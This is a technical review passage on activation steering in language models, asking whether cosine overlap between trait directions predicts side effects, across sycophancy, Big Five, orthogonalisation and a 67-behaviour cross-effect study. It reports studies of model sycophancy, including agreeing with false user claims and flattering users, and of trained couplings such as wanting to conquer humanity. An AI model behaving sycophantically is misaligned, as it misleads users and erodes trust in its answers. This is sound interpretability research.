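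The prompts named characters with extreme ratings on each trait. Traits that people associate may therefore have shared characters, which would make their directions more similar. Leaving the names out lowered the agreement from 0.78 to 0.64 on the 220 traits where a comparison was possible. This is still far above chance, so shared characters explain only part of the agreement.

The first component in Geng and colleagues' data accounted for 37% of the variation and ran from knowledgeable and diligent to ignorant and lazy. The second accounted for 22% and ran from warm to cold. Psychologists have long found the same two dimensions, competence and warmth, in people's impressions of others. Both people and the model can distinguish someone cold and capable from someone kind and foolish, which would not be possible if social desirability alone placed every admired trait on one line. The distinction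 between competence and warmth may explain why the first trait component looked more like self-control in Gemma and Qwen and more like kindness in Llama.

Desirability does seem to matter, though. Among the 32 scales of meaning that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied, the first component corresponded to good versus bad, both in the models and in a survey of 1,750 Americans. The first three components covered more than 45% of the variation in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33% in one with 70 billion, compared with 9% if the scales were perpendicular. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 shifted their answers towards the desirable end of the Big Five traits. GPT-4 shifted more when a prompt contained more of the questionnaire.

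Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, seems to have created little of the axis, at least in Gemma. Lu and colleagues repeated their role analysis on the base version and found that its first component had a cosine of 0.93 with the chat version's. However, the base model was reading answers that the chat model had written, and identical text tends to produce similar activations. The steering experiment on base models is better evidence, because steering along the axis changed what the models themselves wrote. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly conclude that post-training changes how strongly a model expresses traits such as evil without erasing the directions formed in pretraining. Post-training probably adds associations, such as being an AI, to an axis that already existed.

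Extraction can also produce a shared axis. Subtracting the same default from several traits makes their directions overlap even if the traits are unrelated, and a similar effect can make the directions for desirable and undesirable traits partly opposed. Suppose that discouraging flippancy and encouraging calm both leave a model close to its default answers, which have mean activation n. The flippant direction is then f − n and the calm direction n − c, where f and c are the mean activations for flippant and agitated answers. If the three means are perpendicular and equally long, the two directions have a cosine of −0.5, and half of each one's squared length lies along n. A large set of such traits would have a strong first component, with the assistant's usual manner at one end and everything discouraged at the other. Lu and colleagues found this pattern.

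Their role analysis avoids this problem by subtracting the average over all roles. However, it includes separate vectors for fully and partly played versions of the same role, so how far the vectors depart from the assistant varies by design.

Neither problem explains the results from Geng and colleagues, who prompted for both ends of every scale, usually with named characters, and still found two components that accounted for 59% of the variation. The Big Five directions don't depend on a model's default answers either, since Bhandari and colleagues extracted them from existing text. Training text is therefore the best-supported source of shared axes in general, but the strength of the assistant axis may depend considerably on how Lu and colleagues collected their vectors.

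## Steering one trait and scoring the others

The direct way to test whether overlap predicts spillover is to steer one trait, score the others, and compare the changes in their scores with the cosines between the trait directions. Feng and colleagues did this in *PERSONA*, and their results are the strongest evidence so far that overlap does little harm. The side effects they measured were small, had the same sign as the cosine, and added together when they combined vectors.

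### Predictable side effects in PERSONA

Several of their ten trait directions overlap heavily:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as calm people being reliable and outgoing people being impulsive. They then tested the nervous–careless pair. Steering towards nervousness with α = 2 raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. With α = −1 both traits fell, although carelessness started at only 2.8 and so had little room to fall; it dropped to 1.9.

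Next they added the vectors for inventiveness and nervousness. With α = 1, inventiveness alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points and nervousness alone raised it by 7.7. The sum of the two vectors raised it from 2.8 to 11.2, exactly as addition predicts. This is a weak test, because inventiveness contributed so little that almost any rule for combining the effects would predict a similar score. Adding the effects in log-odds, for example, would predict 12.9. Additivity also isn't evidence that cosines predict side effects, because if the later layers respond linearly, side effects will add up whether or not they are proportional to overlap.

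A third experiment held the outgoing vector at α = 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2, at each of five neighbouring layers. Each unit of the compassionate vector raised agreeableness by 5.3 points on average and extraversion by 0.6, a ratio of about 8.8 to 1. The scores were already close to their ceiling, with agreeableness at 91 out of 100 before the compassionate vector was added. In log-odds, the ratio at layer 20 is about 16 to 1. Feng and colleagues treat these two directions as nearly perpendicular, so the experiment shows that little overlap goes with little spillover, but it does not show that large overlap is harmless.

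Scoring errors are unlikely to explain these results. On a sample of 200 answers, the judge model's scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts.

### Comparing spillover with the self-effect

The 18% figure compares a change in carelessness with a change in nervousness, and a point may not mean the same thing on both scales. We can instead compare that change in carelessness with how much carelessness rises when the model is steered towards carelessness itself. Feng and colleagues report the scores needed for this comparison but don't make it.

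| | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in carelessness when steering nervousness | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| Rise in carelessness when steering carelessness | 81.0 | 93.4 |
| First as a share of second, in points | 10% | 16% |
| First as a share of second, in log-odds | 27% | 30% |

If the two vectors are equally long, a cosine of 0.601 predicts a share of about 60%. The observed share is 16% in points and 30% in log-odds, which account for scores flattening near 0 and 100. Overlap therefore predicts the sign of the spillover correctly but overestimates its size by at least a factor of two.

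The shape of the scoring scale can't explain the whole gap. With equally long vectors, steering nervousness with α = 2 moves the activation as far along the carelessness direction as steering carelessness with α = 1.2. Carelessness scored 83.8 when steered directly, even at α = 1, but only 18.2 when nervousness was steered.

Unequal lengths might account for it. Feng and colleagues steer with the raw difference of means in these tests, so the expected share is

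cos(nervous, careless) × |v_nervous| / |v_careless|

and the log-odds result would fit if the carelessness vector were about twice as long as the nervousness vector. The self-effect is also sensitive to the layer. Steering carelessness with α = 1 gave a score of 84.4 at layer 20 but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25, so the same comparison at another layer could give a very different percentage.

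One pair also can't show how well overlap predicts spillover in general. Calm and dependable have the highest cosine in the list, but the unsteered model already scores 96.1 on calm and 93.5 on dependable, so neither could rise much. Carelessness starts at 2.8, so steering towards calm couldn't lower it much either. The outgoing–careless pair would have been a good second test, but Feng and colleagues didn't score it. They also didn't test whether the spillover was symmetric by steering carelessness and scoring nervousness.

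Their safety results also show that a developer who knows the side effects of steering one trait can't assume that steering an overlapping trait will have the same ones. Steering towards carelessness raised the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from 25.3% to 29.1%, while steering towards nervousness lowered it to 21.1%. These opposite effects are compatible with the cosine of 0.601 between the two trait directions, because two directions 53 degrees apart can lie on opposite sides of the plane perpendicular to a third.

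### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found another case where low overlap coincided with little spillover. They studied three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and flattering the user. The claims were simple, such as "18 − 12 = 5", and the researchers kept only questions the model could answer correctly on its own.

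In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a cosine of about 0.07. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Steering began to work at around layer 20, and from there each vector changed its target behaviour strongly and the others very little.

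The result for praise is convincing, but the main experiment could not have detected much of the spillover between the two kinds of agreement, because the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If the two directions had overlapped, steering towards false agreement should have increased true agreement, which could not go any higher, and steering away from true agreement should have reduced false agreement, which was already near zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues also report separating the behaviours on harder tests, including open-ended conversations over several turns, which makes their conclusion more plausible.

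The directions for the two behaviours coincide in some layers and are separate in others, so steering the same behaviours in both kinds of layer would be a good test of whether overlap predicts spillover. But steering had little effect in the early layers, so there was little spillover to compare.

### Strong effects from nearly perpendicular directions

In the PERSONA check, the cosine predicted too much spillover. In Kelkar and colleagues' results, it predicted too little. Three of their role vectors reduced sycophancy nearly as much as a dedicated sycophancy vector, although their cosines with that vector were below 0.17.

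They gave each model 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and asks it to choose between two answers. The sycophancy score is the log-probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. Steering against sycophancy with the dedicated vector, or towards each role, changed the score as follows:

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
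| Dedicated sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Ten random vectors, mean ± standard deviation | −0.15 ± 0.15 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |

All the vectors in the table had the same length within each model, so unequal lengths can't explain these results. In Qwen, the roles' cosines with the dedicated vector were at most about 0.11 in absolute value, which predicts at most 11% of its effect. The three roles actually averaged 98% of its effect in Qwen, compared with 68% in Gemma.

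Compared with random vectors, the Gemma result is much stronger than the Qwen one. In Gemma, the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. If we subtract the random averages from the effects of the roles and the dedicated vector, the roles still have 68% of the dedicated vector's effect. In Qwen, the roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Much of their effect may therefore have come from disturbing the model, which random vectors also do. The same may be true of the dedicated vector's effect in Qwen.

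The comparison also depends on the measure. In Qwen, Judge reduced the score almost as much as the dedicated vector did, but it reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the dedicated vector. In Gemma, all three roles were close to the dedicated vector on both measures, reducing the share by 8.7 to 9.6 points, compared with 8.9.

Kelkar and colleagues selected these three roles from a larger set and tuned the steering strengths on sycophancy questions, so 68% and 98% are not typical of roles in general. Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator had little effect in Gemma. For Scientist and Contrarian, only steering towards the role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, and only steering away from it did so in Qwen. Still, a small cosine doesn't guarantee a small side effect. The dedicated vector is only one direction that affects sycophancy, and the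 roles may act through others.

The five vectors that Yap used to steer an agent had similarly large side effects. No two had a cosine above 0.086, but each changed some other trait more than the one it was meant to steer. The table below gives the effects in standard deviations, with one column for each steered trait. It omits the scores for deference, which are those for autonomy with the sign reversed.

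| Scored trait | Steering autonomy | Steering tool use | Steering persistence | Steering risk-taking | Steering deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk-taking | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The columns for persistence and risk-taking are almost the same, even though the two vectors differ. Both vectors mostly suppressed the agent's usual behaviour, and an inactive agent counts as fully autonomous under this scoring. Much of the shared pattern could therefore result from disrupting the agent, as with random vectors on Qwen 3 32B.

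The low cosines need some caution too, because only the tool-use and risk-taking vectors come from the same layer.

### Equal overlap with unequal effects

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, held overlap nearly constant while the behaviour varied. He built a direction by subtracting Llama-3-8B's activations before it agreed with a user from its activations before it disagreed. He then tested the direction on both sides of each topic, for example by telling the model in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another the opposite. A model that agrees both times is probably just going along with the user.

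Before steering, the model agreed with 93.2% of opinions on such topics and with 95.7% of correct factual statements, such as the Earth being round. The steering direction projected about equally onto the activations for both kinds of agreement. Yet steering reduced agreement with the opinions by 89% and agreement with the facts by only 14%. Both rates started close to 100%, so their starting levels can't explain the gap.

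The model's behaviour before steering predicted the effect better. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. Across 25 topics, this rate correlated with the effect of steering at 0.88. A line fitted to those topics also predicted the effects on 12 new ones, with a correlation of 0.84. Part of the correlation is automatic, because a model that already rejects one side of a topic can't reject it much more. Buchan suggests that the rate may measure how shallow the model's agreement is, rather than sycophancy.

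One prediction was far off. Because the model usually agreed with both sides of a question about the ethics of zoos, the predicted effect was 72%, but the actual effect was 24%.

### Combining traits that are natural or forced

A model's behaviour before steering also matters when two traits are steered at once. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted directions for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. The remaining traits are intractable, either because steering barely changes them or because the model refuses to write the examples needed to extract a direction.

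They then steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, such as sarcastic and conscientious, using α = 2.5 for each vector. In a constructive pair, both traits score at least 50 and neither falls more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a destructive pair, both fall by more than 20 points. In a dominant pair, one trait remains strong while the other falls by more than 20 points.

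| Types of trait | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

In all 40 destructive pairs, both traits had to be forced on the model. If pairs of one forced and one natural trait had failed at the same rate, about 16 of them would have been destructive. But only three of the 19 traits were natural, so the contrast depends heavily on them.

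Cosines predicted the outcome poorly. The average cosine was 0.13 for constructive pairs, −0.02 for dominant pairs and 0.24 for destructive pairs. If steering one trait helped the traits it overlaps with, destructive pairs should have had the lowest average. The averages may partly reflect which traits were steerable. Several destructive pairs combined hostile traits, such as angry and evil, whose directions probably overlap.

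Overshooting is another possible explanation. The sum of two unit vectors with cosine c has length √(2 + 2c), so pairs with more similar directions push the model further. With the average cosines above, though, the sum is only about 12% longer for destructive pairs than for dominant ones, so overshooting probably isn't the whole explanation. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how many pairs failed because the total push was too strong. They also scored only the two steered traits in each pair, so their results show how traits interfere when combined, but not which other traits changed.

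### Vector properties and steering strength

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used single vectors to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation habits, and pirate and public-figure personas. As steering grew stronger, the target trait typically rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily. Past the peak, a change in another trait may reflect broken text more than overlap between trait directions.

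They also tested whether the separation between positive and negative examples predicts steering success. Across the 50 behaviours, separation had a correlation of −0.045 with the average score for the target trait and explained 0.2% of the variation. The test covered only the target trait, not spillover, but spillover is harder to forecast if even the intended effect is unpredictable. It's not entirely clear what they measured, because they describe separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores.

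The type of behaviour made a much larger difference. Steering scored an average of 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model. For public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 from prompting. Bas and Novak argue that steering can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply the facts and vocabulary that a particular character needs.

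They found that using more examples improved steering even though it reduced the separation. If separation means distance between activations, noise may explain this. When a vector is the difference between two averages taken over few examples, random error makes it longer without making it more effective. Length would then be a poor measure of how strongly a vector affects its trait, so scaling the cosine by the vectors' lengths, as in the check on nervousness and carelessness, might not give an accurate forecast even when the lengths are known.

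## Removing the overlap and steering again

Related traits may have overlapping directions but move together for some other reason, so a match between cosines and side effects doesn't show that overlap causes spillover. A more direct test is to alter the directions until they no longer overlap, steer again, and see whether the side effects disappear. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim ran this test on the Big Five, and most of the spillover remained. This may not rule out overlap as the cause, because their methods remove less of the relevant overlap than one might think.

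### Three ways to make directions perpendicular

Orthogonalisation alters a set of directions to make them perpendicular to one another. The directions A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier two-dimensional example, which have a cosine of 0.6, show how the main methods differ.

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation takes the traits in order. It keeps A as it is, subtracts B's component along A, and scales the remainder to length one:

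B − (B · A)A = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1)

A third trait would lose its components along both of these vectors, and so on. The order matters, because if B had come first, B would have stayed the same and A would have become (0.8, −0.6).

Partial projection subtracts only a fraction β of the component, which leaves some overlap. A selective version subtracts the whole component, but only for pairs of directions whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.

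Löwdin orthonormalisation changes all the directions at once. Let the rows of a matrix D be the original directions, each of length one, so that G = DDᵀ is the table of their cosines. The new directions are the rows of

D′ = G^(−1/2) D

where G^(−1/2) is the inverse of the square root of G. They are perpendicular because D′D′ᵀ = G^(−1/2) G G^(−1/2) = I. No other perpendicular set of length-one vectors is closer to the originals overall. In the example, A becomes (0.949, −0.316) and B becomes (0.316, 0.949), so each turns by 18 degrees.

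### Perpendicular directions with similar side effects

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B under six conditions: the original directions, Gram–Schmidt, selective projection, partial projection with β = 0.5, Löwdin, and a softened Löwdin meant to leave some overlap. The layer selection and steering strength stayed the same. But in Llama the softened version left no overlap, with cosines below 10⁻⁸, as with full Löwdin.

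They put the items of a standard questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, to each model as interview questions, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each trait. The shift in a trait is its average rating under positive steering minus its average under negative steering, so it can't exceed 4 points. These are the results for Llama:

| Steered trait | Target shift, original | Target shift, Löwdin | Largest other shift, original | Largest other shift, Löwdin |
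|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Steering towards openness with the Löwdin vector still lowered neuroticism by 3.0 points, slightly more than it raised openness, although the cosine between the two new directions was zero. Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect fell by only 7% in Llama, from 3.08 to 2.86, and by 15% in Ministral, from 2.62 to 2.24. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* likewise found that Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation hardly changed behaviour.

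Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim also report a loss of fluency. For openness, the fluency score, again on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 under positive steering and from 3.8 to 2.8 under negative steering. They attribute this to removing shared components that the model needs to write well.

The baseline for that comparison comes from the earlier paper by Bhandari and colleagues, where steering openness shifted the trait by only 1.2, compared with 3.1 here. Stronger steering alone could explain the lower fluency. Selective projection also barely changed the effects of openness steering (a target shift of 3.1 and a largest side effect of −3.4), yet fluency was just as low. The evidence is better for extraversion, because the target shifts in the two papers match and fluency still fell from 4.9 to 3.8 under positive steering.

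After Gram–Schmidt, positive steering in Llama lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points and extraversion by 3.1 relative to negative steering, when it should have raised both. This probably happened because some of the vectors were reversed. Each Gram–Schmidt vector is what remains of the original after subtraction, so its cosine with the original can't be negative. Yet the reported retention figures, which seem to be these cosines, go down to −1.00, the value for an exactly reversed vector. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim computed the vectors with a QR decomposition, a standard matrix routine that can return any vector with its sign flipped. They conclude that processing the traits in order destroys their meaning, but multiplying the affected vectors by −1 would probably have fixed the problem.

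### What the Löwdin vectors still contain

Löwdin's method makes the new directions perpendicular to one another, but not to the other traits' original directions. The cosines between new and original directions are the entries of

D′Dᵀ = G^(−1/2) G = G^(1/2)

For two traits with cosine c, this matrix has (√(1 + c) + √(1 − c))/2 on the diagonal and (√(1 + c) − √(1 − c))/2 elsewhere. With c = 0.6, each new direction has a cosine of 0.949 with its own original and 0.316 with the other trait's original. If later layers pass the change on unaltered and each trait is measured along its original direction, just over half the spillover should remain.

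The table below shows what each method does when α = 5. Gram–Schmidt gives the first row if it starts with A and the last row if it starts with B.

| Vector used to steer A | Change along A | Change along original B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 0) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Half of the component along B removed, (0.960, −0.281) | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Löwdin, (0.949, −0.316) | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole component along B removed, (0.8, −0.6) | 4.0 | 0 |

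The results are similar for the Big Five. Applying the square root to the cosine table from Bhandari and colleagues' earlier paper lowers the average absolute cosine between a steering direction and the other traits' original directions from 0.39 to 0.18. The largest cosine, between extraversion and openness, falls from 0.68 to 0.35. The new directions have cosines of 0.89 to 0.96 with their own originals. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim report retention of 0.83 to 0.94 for their Llama vectors, so their original vectors probably overlapped somewhat more than the directions in the table.

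The linear theory therefore predicts that spillover will fall by only about half. The observed drops of 7% and 15% are still much smaller than that, which counts against the theory, but two features of the scoring could hide a larger drop.

First, the scale limits shifts to 4 points, and many of the original side effects were around 3, so halving the push on a trait may not halve the shift. Repeating the experiment at lower steering strength would show whether this matters.

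The ratings also seem to come from very few answers. Nearly all the average shifts are multiples of 0.1 for openness steering and 0.125 for extraversion steering, which matches the inventory's ten openness items and eight extraversion items. The judge apparently rated all five traits from answers to questions about the steered trait, so an answer that makes a bad general impression could lower several ratings at once. In an example from the earlier paper, a model steered against conscientiousness plans to copy its essay from a book, then adds "I'll probably fail! Everyone fails at these things!" A judge could reasonably rate that answer as both careless and neurotic.

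Orthogonalisation doesn't remove a shared axis. The sum of five perpendicular unit vectors has length √5, so each vector has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.447, with their mean. Steering along any of them still shifts the model's activations along that mean.

In the Big Five table, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism, the original directions have cosines of 0.59 to 0.81 with their shared axis, and the Löwdin vectors still have cosines of 0.39 to 0.49 with it. For any perpendicular set that spans the same space as the originals, the squares of these cosines add up to one, so lowering the cosine for one trait raises it for others. If the side effects come from later layers responding to the shared axis, orthogonalisation should weaken them but can't eliminate them.

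### Removing the other traits' original directions

Subtracting A's component along B stops A from moving the activation along B's original direction. Doing the same for B gives the vectors (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of −0.6. Removing each vector's overlap with the other's original direction therefore doesn't make the two new vectors perpendicular, so orthogonalisation is the wrong goal.

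Gram–Schmidt makes this subtraction for traits late in the order, since each becomes perpendicular to the original vectors of all earlier traits. It also did better than Löwdin in Llama. The average absolute shift in the other traits was 1.6 points with Gram–Schmidt and 2.2 with Löwdin, while the target shifts were nearly the same, at 3.0 and 3.1. The difference is probably not noise, because the two versions of Löwdin, which should have given nearly identical vectors, differed by only about 0.1 on average.

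Most of the improvement was in two traits. Steering agreeableness moved the other traits by an average of 1.1 points instead of 2.8, but agreeableness itself also shifted less, by 2.7 instead of 3.7. Steering conscientiousness moved openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by at most 0.2, but it moved extraversion by 2.3, about twice as much as with Löwdin. Without the order of the traits, readers can't check whether the traits that improved had lost the most overlap.

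Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) did the subtraction for every trait at once in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They replaced D with G⁻¹D, in which each row is perpendicular to every original direction except its own. Their traits were four values in answers to climate questions: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future ethics. They built each original direction by subtracting activations under a neutral prompt from activations under a prompt for that value. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, probably in part because all four shared the neutral baseline.

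A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the answer that emphasized a given value more. A score of 50% means no change.

| Model | Vectors | Target value | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Corrected | 52.9% | 48.9% |

Pan and colleagues subtract the last column from the one before it to get a net effect, which rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points in the 3B model. They describe the increase as the removal of spillover, but the original vectors had almost no average effect on the other values, despite their large cosines. The correction pushed those values below their unsteered level. This may be because an answer of limited length has less room for other values when it emphasises one, and perhaps the original overlap had been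 offsetting this loss.

On that reading, removing the overlap changed the side effects in the direction the linear theory predicts. In the 8B model, however, the correction left the other values unchanged on average, and the whole gain came from the target.

Results for sycophancy are also mixed. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*) wanted models to stop giving up correct answers when a user merely objects, but to keep correcting wrong answers when shown evidence. The directions for the two behaviours had a cosine of about 0.6. They computed both directions by subtracting activations recorded without any feedback, so some of the overlap may just represent receiving a reply.

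Ma and colleagues subtracted each direction's component along the other and tested 36 combinations of model, steering site and objective. They counted a combination as selective if giving in to pressure didn't increase and updating on evidence improved, both when the evidence came as a reference note and when the user presented it as their own view. The number of selective combinations rose from 5 to 10 overall, but it fell from 2 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the best result in Gemma-3-4B came from the original directions. Removing the overlap seems to help in some settings, but these counts are too small to say how much.

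### Spillover without a component along the other behaviour

The strongest evidence against overlap as the main cause comes from behaviours that a model had learned to associate. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two distinct behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training, the model still showed neither behaviour by default, but steering it towards one of a character's behaviours could bring out the other.

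They then subtracted from the steering vector its whole component along the other behaviour's direction, at the layer of the edit. The target behaviour still reached 100% for all three characters, and the other behaviour remained common:

| Steered behaviour | Other behaviour | Highest rate, original vector | Highest rate, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
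| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

Without the training documents, steering with the original type of vector never produced the other behaviour. Hahm and colleagues also tested each behaviour with its own questions, such as asking for a favourite tree, so a judge's general impression of one set of answers can't explain the result.

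These rates are the highest across all 32 layers and every strength tested. Each comes from ten answers, so one answer changes a rate by 10 points. Removing the component could have reduced spillover at most settings without lowering the maximum much. But the other behaviour still appeared in at least six of ten answers when the vector had no component along that behaviour's estimated direction. Spillover therefore does not require such a component, and later layers must have linked the behaviours in some other way.

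### The overlap that the linear theory says to remove

The linear theory doesn't actually say that removing the direction that induces trait j should prevent spillover into it. Its prediction for the change in trait j, α r_j · (J v_i), can also be written as

α (Jᵀr_j) · v_i

Jᵀr_j is the readout direction of trait j mapped back to the layer of the edit. Steering along v_i should not change trait j if v_i is perpendicular to this vector, so the component to subtract from v_i is the one along Jᵀr_j. This changes only the steering vector, unlike methods that remove a direction from the model's hidden states as it runs.

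The two subtractions can have opposite effects. In the earlier example with a later layer that adds −1.5 times the first coordinate to the second, steering along A with α = 5 changed B's reading by −3. Subtracting B's inducing direction gives (0.8, −0.6), which makes the spillover worse:

0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 9 = −4.8

The readout direction for B, carried back through that layer, is (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting A's component along it gives (0.8, 0.6). Steering with this vector raises A by 4 and leaves B unchanged, even though its cosine with B's inducing direction is 0.96. A cosine near zero between inducing directions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding side effects, even in a perfectly linear model.

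None of these experiments subtracted the readout direction carried back in this way. Subtracting an ordinary probe's direction at the edited layer instead may not work. Pan and colleagues found cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 between the probe and steering directions for the same value in Llama-3.1-8B, so the subtraction would hardly change a steering vector. If the model read values along those probe directions at that layer, the steering vectors would also have little effect on their own targets. But the probes detected whether a question involved a value, not whether an answer emphasised it, so they may be poor estimates of the readout direction. Frising and Balcells fitted nearly perpendicular readout directions for the Big Five, but this doesn't show whether a steering vector for one trait avoids another trait's readout direction.

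The Löwdin results therefore mostly show that making steering vectors perpendicular to each other removes the wrong overlap. Hahm and colleagues' results refute the claim that spillover requires a component along the other trait's inducing direction. Overlap with the readout direction could still cause spillover, and testing that would require estimating J separately for different texts.

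## Forecasting spillover across 67 behaviours

Most steering experiments score only a few traits for each one they steer, too few to show how well overlap predicts spillover in general. Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and scored 67 behaviours each time. They tested how well cosines predict the results, then compared the cosines with a forecast that also estimates what later layers do and how each behaviour is read from them.

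### Measuring the cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours are mostly habits in how a model responds, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies, adding unit tests to code and declining borderline requests. They cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. A behaviour can change only if the prompt leaves room for it, so Ong and colleagues used 16 prompts from each of six sets. For example, "Book me a flight" gives the model a chance to ask a clarifying question, and a message from an angry customer gives it a chance to show empathy.

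Each steering direction is the difference between mean activations at the last token of the prompt, computed over about 50 pairs of prompts. For each direction, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and generated answers at five strengths within it. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a small shift can change the score without changing the most likely rating.

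The side effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

Δ_ij = w_i × (average slope of j's score against strength, over 96 prompts)

where w_i is the width of the range for behaviour i. This is the total change in j's score from one end of the range to the other.

Each Gemma model has 3,432 possible side effects, so a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 172 of them even if none were real. Ong and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged effects to 5%, or about 56 of the 1,124 they flagged in Gemma-3-4B.

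Ong and colleagues also checked whether a push in any direction would produce side effects, as seemed possible from Kelkar and colleagues' Qwen experiment, where random vectors changed sycophancy considerably. In Ong and colleagues' test, random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength moved scores by only about 0.007 points, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, around 30 times as large. This random control was small, with six cells and one random seed. The matrix also held up when they rebuilt it from two separate halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86 between the halves.

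### One pattern behind many side effects

Side effects were very common. Ong and colleagues found a significant effect for 33% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen, an average of 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The largest side effect in that model was a 1.09-point rise in initiative from steering towards clear explanations of policy.

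A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, every side effect is a product of two numbers:

Δ_ij ≈ a_i b_j

The value a_i measures how much steering behaviour i makes answers more elaborate, and b_j measures how much behaviour j increases in more elaborate answers. Initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching have positive b, while punchy copy and minimal answers have negative b. A shared axis would also produce a matrix of products, but under the cosine prediction a and b would be the same list of loadings. Here they can differ, so steering i can raise j even though steering j lowers i.

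Several checks suggest that this pattern is not an artefact of the judge giving longer answers higher scores on many behaviours. On unsteered answers, the strongest pattern in the judge's scores accounts for only 9 to 10% of the variance. A model that predicts side effects from length alone explains 11 to 19% of their variance. When Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length predicts and rebuilt the matrices, the dominant pattern was no weaker.

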